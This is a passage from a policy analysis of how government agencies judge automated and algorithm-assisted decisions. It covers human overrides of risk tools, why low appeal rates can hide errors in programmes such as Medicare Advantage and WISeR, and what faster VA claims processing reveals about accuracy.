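In the other 4,700 cases, the override was right but the written reason was inadequate. VBA had never published guidance on what a reason should contain, so some inadequate ones were to be expected. An inadequate reason makes a decision harder to check, but not wrong. If we count only the overrides that should not have happened, the error rate was 19% for the first two types and about 10% for all five.

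On these figures, about nine in ten overrides were warranted, so a ban would have forced processors to accept many wrong results. But nearly three-quarters of the overrides for repeat examinations were mistakes. Processors had to choose a reason from a list before overriding an examination warning, but this evidently did little to stop them.

The error-free results for the last three types call for some caution because they rest on only 46 files. Finding no errors in ten housebound cases, for instance, is compatible with a true error rate of 20%. VBA staff also reached a different result in fiscal year 2025, judging only about 64% of the overrides of suggested ratings to be accurate. If that were the true rate, the chance of finding no errors in 24 cases would be far below one in a thousand, so chance can't explain the gap. The two reviews must have looked at different kinds of cases or applied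 different standards. Even if VBA's figure is right, about four in five of all the overrides were warranted.

The audit can't show over-reliance, because the auditors sampled only overrides. A processor who accepts a mistaken warning, or a suggested rating that is too low, leaves no override to sample.

VBA used to review overrides routinely. It gave the job to its local quality teams in January 2018, dropped the procedure a year later and removed the duty in 2020. One office told the auditors it had more than 15,000 overrides awaiting review. VBA accepted all the auditors' recommendations and set a deadline of 31 December 2026 to plan and restart reviews that give feedback to individual processors.

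### When the override changes the outcome

Parole officers in Georgia use a tool that scores people leaving prison from 1 to 10 and recommends how closely to supervise them, but officers can choose a different level. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 cases with scores near the cut-offs between levels. Officers overrode the tool in about a quarter of them. Within three years, 55% of the people whom officers moved to closer supervision were arrested again, compared with 62% of those left at the recommended level and 63% of those moved to lighter supervision.

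These groups also differed in other ways, so Assamidanov and Powell, who was a director at the state's supervision department, used the random assignment of officers to parolees to isolate the effect of an override. They found that harsher overrides reduced reoffending and that lenient ones had no significant effect. They take this as a sign that officers see things the tool misses.

The result alone doesn't show that the officers had good judgment. Closer supervision may itself reduce reoffending, in which case moving people up a level at random would have worked too. To show good judgment, the officers would have to do better than random selection by picking the people who gained most from closer supervision. The finding on lenient overrides may be more useful, because it suggests that officers saved resources without a clear rise in crime.

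### Why pretrial officers override

The motives for an override also affect how likely it is to correct an error. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around American pretrial services, most of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there use a tool to calculate a risk score and prepare a report for the judge. They may replace the tool's recommendation with their own, which they also call an override, but the judge makes the final decision.

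Some officers had a broader idea of safety than the tool's designers. One recommended jail for homeless people who used heroin every day, because she feared they would die if released. Another was uneasy about a first arrest for arson, because the lack of a record gave her little to go on. Others worried about how a release would look. One officer said he wouldn't recommend bond for people facing child sex charges because of "the optics of the charge". Another preferred to "let the judge override me" and recommended against releasing people accused of rape, so that nobody could blame pretrial services if a defendant attacked someone else after release.

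An officer who overrides for fear of blame isn't claiming that the tool has misjudged the risk. These overrides also lean towards detention, because a released person who commits a crime can cause a scandal, while the mistake of detaining someone needlessly isn't visible. A recommendation can have the opposite effect by protecting officials from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that they make leniency less risky for the judge.

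Under Virginia's state guidelines, officers should not override more than 15% of recommendations. Riley found that officers could get around this limit by leaving the recommendation alone and adding a written note about aggravating or mitigating circumstances, which could sway the judge without counting as an override. They could also change the inputs. One officer described going back to the answers on employment and drug use when a person was close to the cutoff, to see whether a different answer would change the recommendation. Even honest answers varied, since two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a person had to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed.

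Riley suggests four questions about any such intervention: whether formal rules govern it, whether it leaves a record that identifies the officer, who can see it, and whether it breaks an explicit rule. A formal override in Virginia leaves a written justification, but a changed answer about drug use may look like an ordinary input, in which case the final decision will count as agreement with the tool.

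Officers' advice can also make the figures on judges' overrides harder to interpret. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers advised departing from the tool in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. Judges were more than 20 percentage points less likely to release defendants in those cases than others with similar scores and records. Some of the judges' overrides may therefore have been decisions to follow an officer's advice.

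### What an override log must record

A count of overrides with a box for comments would not have been enough for any of these studies. A useful log needs at least the following:

| What to record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The score, recommendation and inputs exactly as displayed, with the version of the tool | De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the faulty scores only because they knew what workers had seen |
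| Every later change to an input or recommendation, with the name of the person who made it | Officers can alter the result without a formal override |
| The final decision, and whether it was harsher or more lenient than the recommendation | The two directions do different kinds of harm, and in bail cases only the lenient one has an outcome that anyone can check |
| Whether the override survived to the final decision | About one in ten of the overrides in VBA's data could not be confirmed in a final decision made at about the same time |
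| The fact behind the override, where it appears in the file, and whether the tool had already counted it | This separates new information from a different view of the same facts |
| The decision-maker, anyone who advised or approved the override, and how the case was assigned | Comparing officials fairly requires similar cases |
| The later outcome, and separate findings on whether the decision was right and whether the reason was adequate | A right decision can have a poor reason, and a person released for good reasons may still miss court |

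Staff should write down the reason for an override when they decide, before anyone knows how the case will turn out. The reason should be specific enough for a reviewer to check, such as "The employer confirmed by phone that he starts work on Monday, and the tool lists him as unemployed," rather than "professional judgment." If the same correction keeps appearing, the agency knows which input to fix.

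The log also has to cover cases where the official accepted the recommendation. These don't need a written reason every time, but they need the same record of what the tool displayed and what the official decided, so that reviewers can sample them too. Reviewing only the overrides would miss the wrong recommendations that officials accepted.

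## Why few appeals need not mean few errors

When an official accepts a wrong recommendation, there is no override to review, but the person affected can still appeal. Agencies therefore like to cite low appeal rates as a sign that few decisions are wrong. But most people who receive an unwelcome decision don't appeal, and the share who do can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decisions. The appeal rate would be a reasonable measure of error if nearly everyone who suffered a wrong decision appealed.

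### The steps between an error and its correction

Several things have to go right before an appeal corrects a wrong decision. The person has to receive notice of the decision and understand it well enough to suspect a mistake, which is difficult if the letter gives no reasons or leaves out the tool's part in it. She needs the means to appeal, such as a lawyer, a doctor who will write in support, or enough English to fill in the form. She also needs enough time to appeal before the deadline and before the harm is done. Then a reviewer independent of the first decision has to examine the case properly and reach the right decision.

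Losses compound at each step. Suppose 80% of wrongly denied people receive a clear notice, half of those suspect a mistake, half of those have the means to appeal, half of those file in time, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors that reach them. The share of errors corrected is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to search for discrepancies in claimants' records and accuse people of fraud, often without an official looking at the file. The agency sent many of its questions to online accounts that former claimants had stopped checking. The system could treat a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding, with a penalty of up to four times the supposed overpayment. People then had 30 days to appeal, but some didn't know about the finding.

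The agency later re-examined the files for 22,427 of the fully automated findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. A count of appeals could not have produced that figure, because it would have left out everyone who missed the notice or the deadline. No official made the final decision in these cases, so MiDAS isn't evidence about deference, but people can miss a notice just as easily when an official makes the decision.

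### How appeals can fall while errors double

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 denials, 2,000 of them wrong, and 5% of the wrongly denied people appeal, compared with 1% of the rightly denied. The agency then changes its system. Errors double, but the new letters are harder to follow and both appeal rates halve.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Right denials | 8,000 | 6,000 |
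| Appeals by wrongly denied people | 100 (5%) | 100 (2.5%) |
| Appeals by rightly denied people | 80 (1%) | 30 (0.5%) |
| **Total appeals** | **180** | **130** |
| Overturn rate, if reviewers are always right | 56% | 77% |
| Wrong denials that stand | 1,900 | 3,900 |

Appeals fall by 28%, while the number of wrong denials that stand more than doubles. An agency that reported only the fall in appeals would seem to have improved.

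The overturn rate rises here from 56% to 77%, which is the right direction, but only because the likelihood of appealing fell by the same proportion in both groups. If the change had mainly discouraged people with good cases, the overturn rate could have fallen too.

### Why the overturn rate does not apply to unappealed decisions

It is tempting to take the overturn rate as the error rate for all decisions. Before the change, reviewers overturned 56% of the appealed denials, although only 20% of all denials were wrong. Wrongly denied people were five times as likely to appeal, so their cases were heavily over-represented. If reviewers always reach the right answer, the relationship is:

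Odds that an appealed denial is wrong = odds that any denial is wrong × how many times likelier wrongly denied people are to appeal

The odds are the number of wrong denials for each right one. In this example, they are 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25, for all denials. Wrongly denied people are five times as likely to appeal as rightly denied people, so the odds among appeals are 1.25, or 100 wrong denials to 80 right ones. An agency can observe the odds among its appeals, but it can't use them to calculate the odds for all denials without knowing how many of the people who didn't appeal had a good case.

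The overturn rate can also be lower than the true error rate if people with good cases are less likely to appeal than people with bad ones. This might happen because the sickest patients have the strongest claims but the least energy to pursue them.

Appeals alone can only narrow the error rate to a range. In the first column of the table, reviewers have confirmed 100 errors and 80 correct denials, and nobody has checked the other 9,820, so the error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 99.2%. The width of that range always equals the share of decisions that nobody appealed.

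### What Medicare Advantage appeals show

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which private insurers provide publicly funded health coverage for older and disabled people. The insurers require advance approval, called prior authorization, for many expensive services. Some use AI to help review the requests, but the national figures don't separate those reviews from the rest.

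KFF, an American health-policy organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those (about 380,000).

Appeals can look rare or fairly common, depending on whether an insurer reports them as a share of all decisions or of denials. They amount to 0.9% of all 52.8 million decisions. But hardly anyone appeals an approval, so the share of denials appealed is less misleading.

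The reversals amount to about 9% of all denials. The share of all denials that were wrong depends on how likely wrongly denied patients were to appeal compared with rightly denied ones, which the data don't show. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, about 81% of all denials were wrong. If the wrongly denied were five times as likely to appeal, the figure is about 45%, and if they were twenty times as likely, about 17%.

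Even the 9% may include refusals that weren't errors. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case, the insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had, though the patient still waited longer for care.

The newest figures don't establish an improvement, though they look like one. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the overturn rate for 2025 at 67%. That figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. The 2024 figure covered more insurers and all requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals their percentages are based on, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

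Overturn rates also depend on whether someone outside the insurer reviews its appeal decisions. In 2025, large insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two. Federal inspectors have suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers review their own denials more carefully because they expect this outside review, which may help explain Medicare Advantage's higher overturn rate. If so, a high overturn rate is partly a sign that the appeal system works.

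A very low appeal rate can coexist with a high rate of success. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, prior authorization applies to a short list of services. KFF's figures for 2022 show how differently people responded to denials:

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
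| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

The equipment decisions had the lowest appeal rate of the three, but nearly two-thirds of the few people who appealed won. Perhaps only people with overwhelming cases appealed, or perhaps many others had equally good cases and gave up. To find out, an agency would have to review the 98.5% of decisions that nobody appealed.

### Nursing care denials that collapse on appeal

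*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024, the 19 insurers in the review denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

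Of every 1,000 denials, then, about 180 were appealed. Insurers reversed about 171 of those and upheld about 9. Nobody appealed the other 820. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused medically necessary care, and that the denials without an appeal were a cause for concern. Both conclusions are fair, but the 95% reversal rate covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't show that 95% of all denials were mistakes.

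*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's) reports an overturn rate of 99.7% for UnitedHealth, the largest insurer. At that rate, appeals hardly separate good denials from bad ones. Either almost every appealed denial was indefensible, or the insurer gives in to nearly anyone who persists or sends more documents. Either way, whether a patient got the care depended heavily on whether somebody appealed.

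A patient who needs nursing care after an operation has to go somewhere when the hospital discharges her. If her family has already taken her home or paid for a bed themselves, an appeal may seem pointless even if the denial was wrong.

### WISeR and denials that never reach an appeal

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states. Private companies use AI to help review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections in the spine. A clinician has to review every refusal, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation".

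A patient can't formally appeal a non-affirmation when it arrives. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's watchdog, sets out the steps. After a non-affirmation, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. To reach the appeals process, she has to provide the treatment anyway, submit a claim and have Medicare deny it. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, she must also warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not cover the treatment.

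Many patients will not take that risk. Those who go without treatment have no claim to appeal. If the doctor resubmits the request and succeeds, the first refusal may well have been a mistake, but it doesn't appear in the appeal figures either. WISeR could therefore refuse many justified requests and still have an appeal rate close to zero.

Patients can also drop out before they are denied anything. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had driven two and a half hours each way every quarter for an injection in his spine. Under WISeR, he made one trip only to learn that he needed approval, and another to get the injection. His clinic then wanted him to come in again to fill out a form about how he felt, and he didn't go. If he never has the next injection, there will be no denial or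 appeal to count.

Records from the trial's first months also show failures to give notice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the programme's current design, sued for the documents and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. They show that one request had waited 83 days for an answer, against a target of 72 hours. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These figures don't prove that the refusals were wrong, because CMS had picked treatments it suspected doctors of overusing.

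*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a further 800 pages in October. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in those pages from CMS to four of the six companies. On 6 February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter. Later that month, CMS learned that Zyter, the Arizona company, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. In March, CMS told Virtix that providers had complained of blank or incomplete letters. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. Even if that is true, a sound clinical review doesn't help a patient who never receives the reasons for a refusal. Hanson notes that the CMS letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

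The companies also have a financial interest in how many people appeal. They earn a share of the savings from refusals, and CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that they lose the payment for any refusal that a doctor gets reversed by resubmitting the request or appealing. This discourages bad refusals if patients and doctors usually fight them, but the company keeps the money for any that go unchallenged. So CMS also audits decisions and pays companies less if they do badly, but EFF found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%.

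WISeR is reducing how much treatment people receive, according to early results from a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised by Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six states relative to others, and other targeted services fell by about 20%. WISeR is working as intended if those treatments were mostly wasteful, but it is doing harm if many were necessary. Appeals can't show which is true, because people who didn't have the treatment have nothing to claim for.

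### Harsh judges who face few appeals

Unequal access to appeals can also hide differences between decision-makers. In *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, Hausman (2016) studied American immigration judges, who decide whether to deport people. Some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues but, according to Parker (2015), were no more likely to have a decision reversed on appeal.

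If the judges had similar cases but deported people at different rates, they can't all have been right, though the lenient judges may have been the ones making mistakes. One purpose of an appeal system is to reduce such differences.

Hausman traced the failure to the way cases reach the Board of Immigration Appeals. Harsher judges were "also less patient", he told Stanford News (2015). They ordered deportation sooner, which gave people less time to find a lawyer. Immigrants without lawyers almost never appealed, so the board rarely saw harsh judges' quick decisions against them. The harsh judges' cases that it did see were more like those of other judges.

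These judges were not using an AI tool, so the study is a useful test of appeals on their own. An algorithm that led some officials to make harsher and quicker decisions could go unnoticed in the same way. Hausman's proposed remedies include translated forms, a simpler application process and a change in how appeal bodies review a judge's refusal to postpone a hearing.

### When reviewers have a target for upholding decisions

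The last step, an independent review, can fail even when people do appeal. In Britain, someone who disagrees with a benefits decision usually has to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider it before going to an independent tribunal. The department used to set its reviewers a target of upholding 80% of the original decisions. In the year to March 2017 they upheld 87.5%. The department dropped the target around the end of 2017, after heavy criticism.

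The target had an innocent interpretation: the department could use it to judge the original decisions, since reviewers should uphold most of them if officials get them right the first time. But reviewers can also raise the figure simply by agreeing. If 30 of every 100 decisions they review are wrong, upholding 80 leaves at least 10 errors in place. The people affected then have to start a second appeal, and some will give up.

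An agency that sets such a target can no longer use the result as evidence that its decisions are good. The same problem arises if managers judge reviewers by how many cases they close, since upholding a decision often takes less work than replacing it.

### Contesting detention without contesting the score

Risk scores are also hard to judge from appeals, because the law usually lets a person challenge the decision but not the score. The Dane County judges who reviewed bail rarely looked at the tool's printout, so their decisions to lower bail or leave it unchanged did not show whether the score was right.

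How a defendant can challenge the score depends on what is wrong with it. A false input is the easiest mistake to prove. Suppose the man in the Wisconsin case came to court a few hours late and a clerk recorded a failure to appear. The tool would add two points to his next total if his earlier missed hearing was still less than two years old. He could contest this with the court record, but he would have to know that the tool had counted the later hearing as missed, and his lawyer would probably have only minutes with the printout.

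He would find it much harder to argue that a missed hearing should be worth fewer points, because he would need outcome data on thousands of other people. Some makers don't even disclose the weights their tools use. The maker of COMPAS, a commercial tool, treated its method as a trade secret, but in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court still allowed judges to consider its scores at sentencing, subject to written warnings about the tool's limits. The defendant could check the information about himself but not how the tool had weighed it.

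Even with full disclosure, one case can't disprove a probability. If a tool gives 100 people a 30% risk of missing court and 70 of them would turn up if released, the tool is well calibrated, and none of the 70 can show that their score was a mistake. They can argue only that the court set the risk threshold for jail too low.

Appeals also miss most errors that understate risk. A defendant whose score is too low has no reason to complain, and the person he may go on to harm doesn't know there is anything to contest. Spanish women whose danger VioGén underrates are in a better position, because they know about the threat and can go to court. Lobna Hemid went to court, but a count of appeals against VioGén's ratings would not have included her.

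The same gap exists in health coverage. According to the records EFF obtained, Innovaccer, the WISeR company in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. Any wrong approvals would have cost Medicare money, but no patient would have appealed them.

### When appeals do carry information

Appeals can still help reveal errors, because if access to appeals stays the same, their number rises when errors do. In the 10,000-denial example, suppose errors double but the appeal rates remain at 5% and 1%. Appeals then rise from 180 to 260, an increase of 44%, which an attentive agency would notice. Appeals are more informative when appealing is easy, when people get help with it, or when every adverse decision is automatically reviewed. If a competent independent reviewer checked all 10,000 denials, the overturn rate would equal the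 error rate.

Comparisons within one appeal system can also be useful. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that decides requests for insurers, handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's review. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that did the work themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion report, found that overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86% between insurers. Differences in who appealed could explain part of this gap, but it is wide enough for a regulator to use in deciding which files to read first.

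The reasons for a reversal are often more useful than the number of reversals, because one successful appeal can expose a fault that affects thousands of people. Based on a study of American disability benefits, *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* proposes that federal courts not only decide each case but also analyse appeals data to find problems that recur across an agency's decisions.

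Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when an agency ignores the reasons people don't appeal. From 2016 the government compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with their annual tax records and, where it had no better information, spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, would be treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income while on benefits. She would have to find old payslips to clear herself, and many people in her position paid debts they didn't owe.

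In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The flaw he identified applied to every debt calculated that way. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions made at his level, and the government didn't appeal to a higher one. It kept using the method until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court, and the next year it promised to refund A$721 million. Appeals had revealed the fault more than two and a half years before the government conceded that case, but a dashboard with only the number of appeals would not have shown it.

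### Appeal figures worth publishing

An agency that wants to learn from appeals should report them as a share of adverse decisions, alongside the raw counts, and break them down by factors such as the type of decision, the office, the person's language, and whether the person had a lawyer or other help. HHS OIG found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of those from everyone else. If those residents also appealed less often, a low overall appeal rate would hide the problem. A group with few appeals and a high overturn rate, like the people refused medical equipment in 2022, should be among the first the agency investigates.

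The figures should also cover cases that never become formal appeals. In a June letter on WISeR published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for the appeal and overturn rates and for the percentage of refused requests that eventually led to a paid claim. That percentage would include successful resubmissions but miss patients who gave up, so CMS would also need to count the refusals after which nobody resubmitted the request or filed a claim.

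Reviewers should record why they changed a decision, in categories that lead to different action:

| Reason for reversal | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| New evidence arrived after the first decision | Find out why it was missing, and whether the original request made clear what was needed |
| The tool used a wrong or outdated fact | Correct the source and search for other cases that used it |
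| The tool or the official misapplied a rule | Recheck every decision that relied on the same reading, including those nobody appealed |
| The reviewer weighed the same facts differently | Compare similar cases to see whether officials are inconsistent or the rule is unclear |
| The agency gave way without examining the merits | Count it separately, since it shows nothing about whether the first decision was right |

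KFF notes that American insurers don't have to publish the reasons for their appeal decisions or break the results down by service, which makes differences between insurers hard to interpret. Even complete reasons would cover only the decisions that people appealed, so the agency also has to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions for errors.

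## What faster decisions say about their quality

Speed is the easiest of the adoption metrics to defend, because delay itself harms people. Someone waiting in jail for a hearing loses days of freedom even if the judge decides correctly, and a disabled veteran has rent to pay while an agency looks for his records. Medical Xpress (2019) cites an estimate by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that in one quarter of 2016 the department counted 7% of cases as "resolved" because the veterans had died waiting. Foxglove, a group that campaigns on the fair use of technology, reports that 90,686 asylum cases in Britain were awaiting a first decision at the end of 2024.

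A quick decision can help even if it is wrong, because the person can challenge it sooner. But many people never challenge a wrong decision, and for them a faster system only means an earlier loss. The value of a time saving therefore depends on how the agency achieved it.

### Searching, reading and judging

VA staff use a tool called Automated Decision Support to process disability claims. It retrieves records and sorts the evidence in a veteran's file, so staff have less searching to do. For example, it can check whether someone in the Navy served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, which can affect entitlement.

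The tool also reduces how much staff have to read. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress that staff have the information in front of them "without having to look through thousands of pages of medical records", the technology news site MeriTalk reported. Staff see a summary and screens that mark each requirement as satisfied.

An official can save time by reading a summary instead of the file, and still more by accepting what the screen shows without judging the case. Only the second is deference, because an official who reads the summary may still think hard about it. But that official can't weigh evidence that the summary leaves out.

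Decisions can be fast because the person approving them has stopped reviewing them, as a case in VA's Philadelphia office shows. In 2024 the inspector general received an allegation that a senior employee was "blindly" approving hundreds of disability decisions a day. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) confirmed the problem. At 300 approvals a day, an eight-hour shift allows 96 seconds for each. Quality reviewers had looked at less than 1% of the employee's work, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. An employee can skip this kind of review whether a colleague or an algorithm prepared the decision.

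An average processing time doesn't show which of these kinds of saving occurred, mainly because agencies measure it in calendar days rather than minutes of attention. Paul Shute, a former director of VA's benefits automation, told the military news outlet The War Horse that about 86% of the time a claim was pending was spent gathering and understanding the evidence and then giving the veteran a decision. Making the decision was one of the quickest steps. The average could fall by weeks because records arrive sooner, while staff decide as carefully as before. It could also fall because staff barely look at the files, which shortens everyone's wait.

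### From 141 days to 81

VA's average processing time fell from 141.5 days in January 2025 to 80.7 days by spring 2026. Devlin gave automation much of the credit, but VA had also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, who were gaining experience, and in 2025 it raised compulsory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month. Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House veterans' committee, said VA had predicted in 2022 that claims would surge and then decline after that year's PACT Act extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances. The average alone isn't enough to tell how many of the roughly 60 days each of these factors saved.

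The average processing time also depends on which claims staff finish first. Suppose easy claims take 40 days and hard ones take 200. If staff complete equal numbers of each, the average is 120 days. If they switch to four easy claims for every hard one, it falls to 72 days, although no claim is processed any faster. GAO reports that the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) recognised this risk and also tracked how long unfinished claims had been waiting. Devlin told a House hearing that the claims left in the backlog were more complex, according to a summary in The Nimitz Group's *Faster, Better, or Both?*. If so, some of the fall in the average may have come from the order in which staff processed claims.

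### Why 94% accuracy can mean 73%

VA responds to worries about haste by citing an accuracy rate of about 94%, its highest in two years. This is the share of issues that staff decide correctly. An issue is usually one medical condition, and veterans often claim several at once. GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014) gives the example of a claim for five conditions with a mistake in one, which counts as 80% accurate when measured by issue but 0% when measured by claim.

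If each issue has a 94% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that a claim with five issues has no errors is:

0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.73, or 73%

Five is a realistic number. The average was 4.9 issues per claim in 2013, up from 2.8 four years earlier.

VA also measures accuracy by claim, and that rate is higher than 73%. At a hearing in April 2026, Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that it was 83.31%, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). The formula would give that rate for about three issues per claim. Errors may also cluster, since one missing service record can cause errors on several issues in the same claim without affecting other claims.

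The two rates also cover different mistakes. Under the rules GAO described in 2014, rating a condition at 10% instead of 20% was always an issue error, but it was a claim error only if it changed the veteran's current payment. The claim rate therefore left out some mistakes that could cost the veteran money later. Counting them all would have lowered the claim rate by about two percentage points in 2013.

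Sandra Flint, another VA official, defended the issue rate at the April hearing, saying that it shows where the problems are, whereas the claim rate treats a claim with one mistake as entirely wrong. That makes the issue rate useful to managers planning training, but the claim rate is more useful to a veteran, who wants to know whether the whole decision is right. At a claim rate of 83.31%, about 500,000 of the 3 million claims VA completed in fiscal year 2025 would have at least one error.

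The official figures don't show that speed has made decisions worse. The three-month issue accuracy rate, which has a target of 98%, was about 97% in early 2022, before the hiring drive. According to VA, it had fallen to 90% by the end of the Biden administration, then rose while processing times fell. New staff make more mistakes, so accuracy would probably have recovered as they learned the job, even if the tool had introduced some errors.

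### Defective letters and wrong payments

The inspector general has closely examined one part of VA's automation, which processes claims for the monthly benefit available to surviving family when a veteran dies because of a service-related condition. A rules-based system scans the death certificate and the application. If every rule is met, the system can grant the claim and send the letter with no human involvement, and staff handle the remaining claims.

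VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The auditors checked 160 of them and reached two separate findings:

| | Decisions affected | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or procedural deficiency in the decision or letter | At least 8,000 | The decision listed only the death certificate as evidence, or the letter left out findings in the survivor's favour |
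| Legal error that led to an improper payment | At least 190 (about 2%) | The system granted the benefit for a condition unrelated to military service, or failed to check that the claimant was eligible |

Most of the grants were supported by the evidence. The headline of Weston (2026), *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, is wrong, because a badly written letter doesn't ruin a claim that the agency has correctly granted. Some of the deficiencies were trivial, such as an internal form that listed items in the wrong order. Others could matter later, because a finding in the survivor's favour generally binds VA in future reviews, and she needs to know about it if a dispute arises.

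The 2% is the better guide to whether the system paid the right people, and it represents at least $2.7 million. The auditors describe one automated grant that led to continuing improper payments to a survivor, and deciding a case like that faster only makes the improper payments start sooner.

Automation caused some of these problems. In April 2020 a VBA analyst reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The agency closed the report that month without changing anything, and the auditors found similar errors in decisions from late 2025. A faulty rule causes the same omission every time it is applied, whereas a person might forget to list a document occasionally.

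Other deficiencies may have been just as common in manual work. The auditors found at least 7,900 decisions without the long explanation that VBA's manual required, but VBA staff said claims processors often left it out too. VBA dropped the requirement in March 2025. The review had no matching sample of manual decisions, so it can't show whether the automated ones were worse overall. Like Michigan's fully automated fraud findings, these grants aren't evidence about deference.

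VBA's quality checks were unlikely to catch the faulty letters. The checklist for automated claims covered whether the system had read the data correctly, followed its rules and rightly granted the benefit. Unlike the checklist for manual claims, it didn't cover the summary of evidence or everything the law requires in a letter.

### How much error comes from automation

The evidence about the tool is less direct for disability claims, where a person makes the final decision. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas (2026), GAO's chief scientist, told Congress that VA had not fully carried out 15 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made about the programme since 2021. Thomas also warned that generative AI can be so opaque that users, and even VA, may struggle to detect its errors, which is a reason to test such tools before relying on them. But the testimony draws on earlier reports, many of them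 about training, medical examinations and older computer systems, and gives no estimate of how many wrong decisions automation has caused.

In November 2026 an investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism linked the two trends more directly. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reports employees' accounts of the tool making mistakes that can cause errors, delays and denials. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed, although it let him process more claims.

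Such accounts are good evidence of how the tool can cause a wrong decision. If it overlooks a medical record and the processor trusts the summary, the veteran may lose a benefit. Flint told Congress that staff can find missing information, but they first have to realise that something is missing. Employees can't tell from their own cases what share of all errors the tool causes. To find out, somebody would have to compare error rates for similar claims with and without the tool, or trace a random sample of errors to their causes.

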